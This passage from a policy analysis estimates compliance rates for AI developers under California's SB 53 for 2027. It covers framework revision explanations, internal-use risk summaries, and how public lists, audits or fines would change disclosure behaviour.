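Developers usually prepare these documents for the launch, so most of those that appear at all will appear on time.

Developers are likely to do worst on completeness. The 82 percent figure for trials comes from a lenient check, since the CTIS researchers looked at only two of the 24 required items. Of the 20 American agencies that listed their uses of AI, only five, or 25 percent, gave complete information about every use. The estimate of 50 percent is about halfway between these two figures. Under the definition used here, the three OpenAI system cards that lack the promised risk tiers would all be incomplete, even if a court accepted the company's argument that its other tests satisfied the law.

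A more lenient count would treat any document with some risk results as complete. The completeness rate might then be 90 percent, which would raise full compliance from about 40 to 73 percent.

### Reasons for changes to frameworks

Companies gave some public account of 15 of the 19 consecutive framework revisions that Zhu identified, including ones from before SB 53. Zhu also found that companies replaced a file nine times without giving it a new version number, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. Counting these two as unexplained revisions lowers the rate to 15 of 21, or 71 percent. Since January 2026, companies have given an account of eight of nine revisions, or 89 percent. The estimate of 80 percent is the midpoint of 71 and 89 percent.

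The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so companies may disagree with this count. A company that used a narrower definition than Zhu's would owe fewer explanations and could report a higher compliance rate.

The on-time rate is 95 percent because companies that explain a revision usually do so when they publish the new text, and the law gives them another 30 days.

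Many explanations will still not justify the change. A company can report in its changelog that a threshold moved without giving the reason. In Zhu's sample, companies left out 30 percent of the material changes, and so gave no justification for them. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold for AI research partly through an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

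One explanation Zhu considers is that changelog writers know only about the changes they intended. That would make the omissions uneven but not biased, so it doesn't explain why companies were vaguer about the commitments they weakened. More staff would therefore probably not solve the whole problem.

The 45 percent estimate counts a company as complying as long as it gives reasons for the main changes. If readers also had to be able to identify every material change, none of the eight prose accounts that Zhu traced would pass, because even the best one left 48 percent of the changes unclear.

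### Decisions about internal use

A large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025). The developer doesn't have to publish what it decided, and only the state sees the required summary of risks from internal use.

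The estimated filing rate starts at 80 percent. Adding 15 points because only a few well-staffed companies have to file, and subtracting 10 because no reporter or customer will notice a missing summary, brings it to 85 percent. The estimated on-time rate rises only from 76 to 80 percent, because developers can choose a convenient schedule but have no launch to remind them of the deadline.

The estimate for completeness is close to a guess because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the European code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. It is the same as the estimate for transparency reports, but with a wider range.

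Public disclosure of these decisions needs a separate estimate, because no law requires it. By the end of 2027, for 5 to 15 percent of the models they use extensively in-house, developers will probably have explained publicly before the model's release why they considered that use acceptable. Some developers already publish related information. Anthropic gave benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. These disclosures describe what a model can do or how the company uses it, but not why the company judged that use safe.

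### How a list, audits or a fine would change the estimates

The next table shows the level of full compliance if each measure alone had been in force throughout 2027. The effects can't simply be added.

| Duty | No new measure | Public list of due records | Independent audits | First fine under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 60% (40–80) | 65% (45–85) | 70% (50–85) | 75% (55–90) |
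| Transparency report | 40% (25–60) | 45% (30–60) | 55% (40–70) | 60% (45–75) |
| Reasons for framework changes | 35% (15–60) | 40% (20–60) | 50% (30–70) | 55% (35–70) |
| Summary of internal-use risks | 35% (10–65) | 40% (15–65) | 55% (35–75) | 45% (20–70) |

We assume the public list would halve the share of records that developers don't post and the share of posted records that are late, since trial sponsors often responded quickly when a regulator named an overdue trial. For transparency reports, posting would rise from 87 to 93.5 percent and punctuality from 93 to 96.5 percent. Completeness would stay at 50 percent because a list can't show whether a document is any good, so full compliance would reach only 45 percent. To include the confidential summaries in the list, the state would have to publish whether it had received each one, which it could do without revealing the contents.

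We assume that audits would close a third of the gap in completeness. We also assume they would halve the shares of internal-use summaries that are missing or late, because an auditor can ask for proof of filing. No study has measured the effect of such audits on AI developers, so these fractions are guesses. They are modest because auditors' abilities are currently limited. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the two highest not yet feasible. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor in 2027 would therefore be much better at finding a missing section than a falsified result.

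Even so, people with access can find problems that no reader of a published framework could. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so the requirement can affect the 2027 figures only if developers prepare early.

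We assume that a first fine would close a third of the gap in all three rates for public records, and a sixth for the confidential summaries, where developers are less likely to be caught. The main precedent is the European duty to publish summaries of training data, which major developers published only as the regulator's power to fine them approached. The effect would also depend on the reason for the fine. A fine for a missing report would mostly affect whether developers post reports, while a fine for omitting a promised assessment would make every developer check its reports against its framework.

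California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not have this effect even if the state wins. A penalty for unsafe testing and misleading the public would give developers a strong reason to improve security and be careful about public assurances, but a weaker reason to complete their transparency reports.

A fine for broken promises could also lead developers to promise less. If OpenAI removed the risk tiers from its governance framework, its next system card could omit them and still count as complete. The measured compliance rate would then rise even though readers learned less. Anyone measuring compliance at the end of 2027 should therefore also compare the assessments each developer promises in its framework with those it promised a year earlier.
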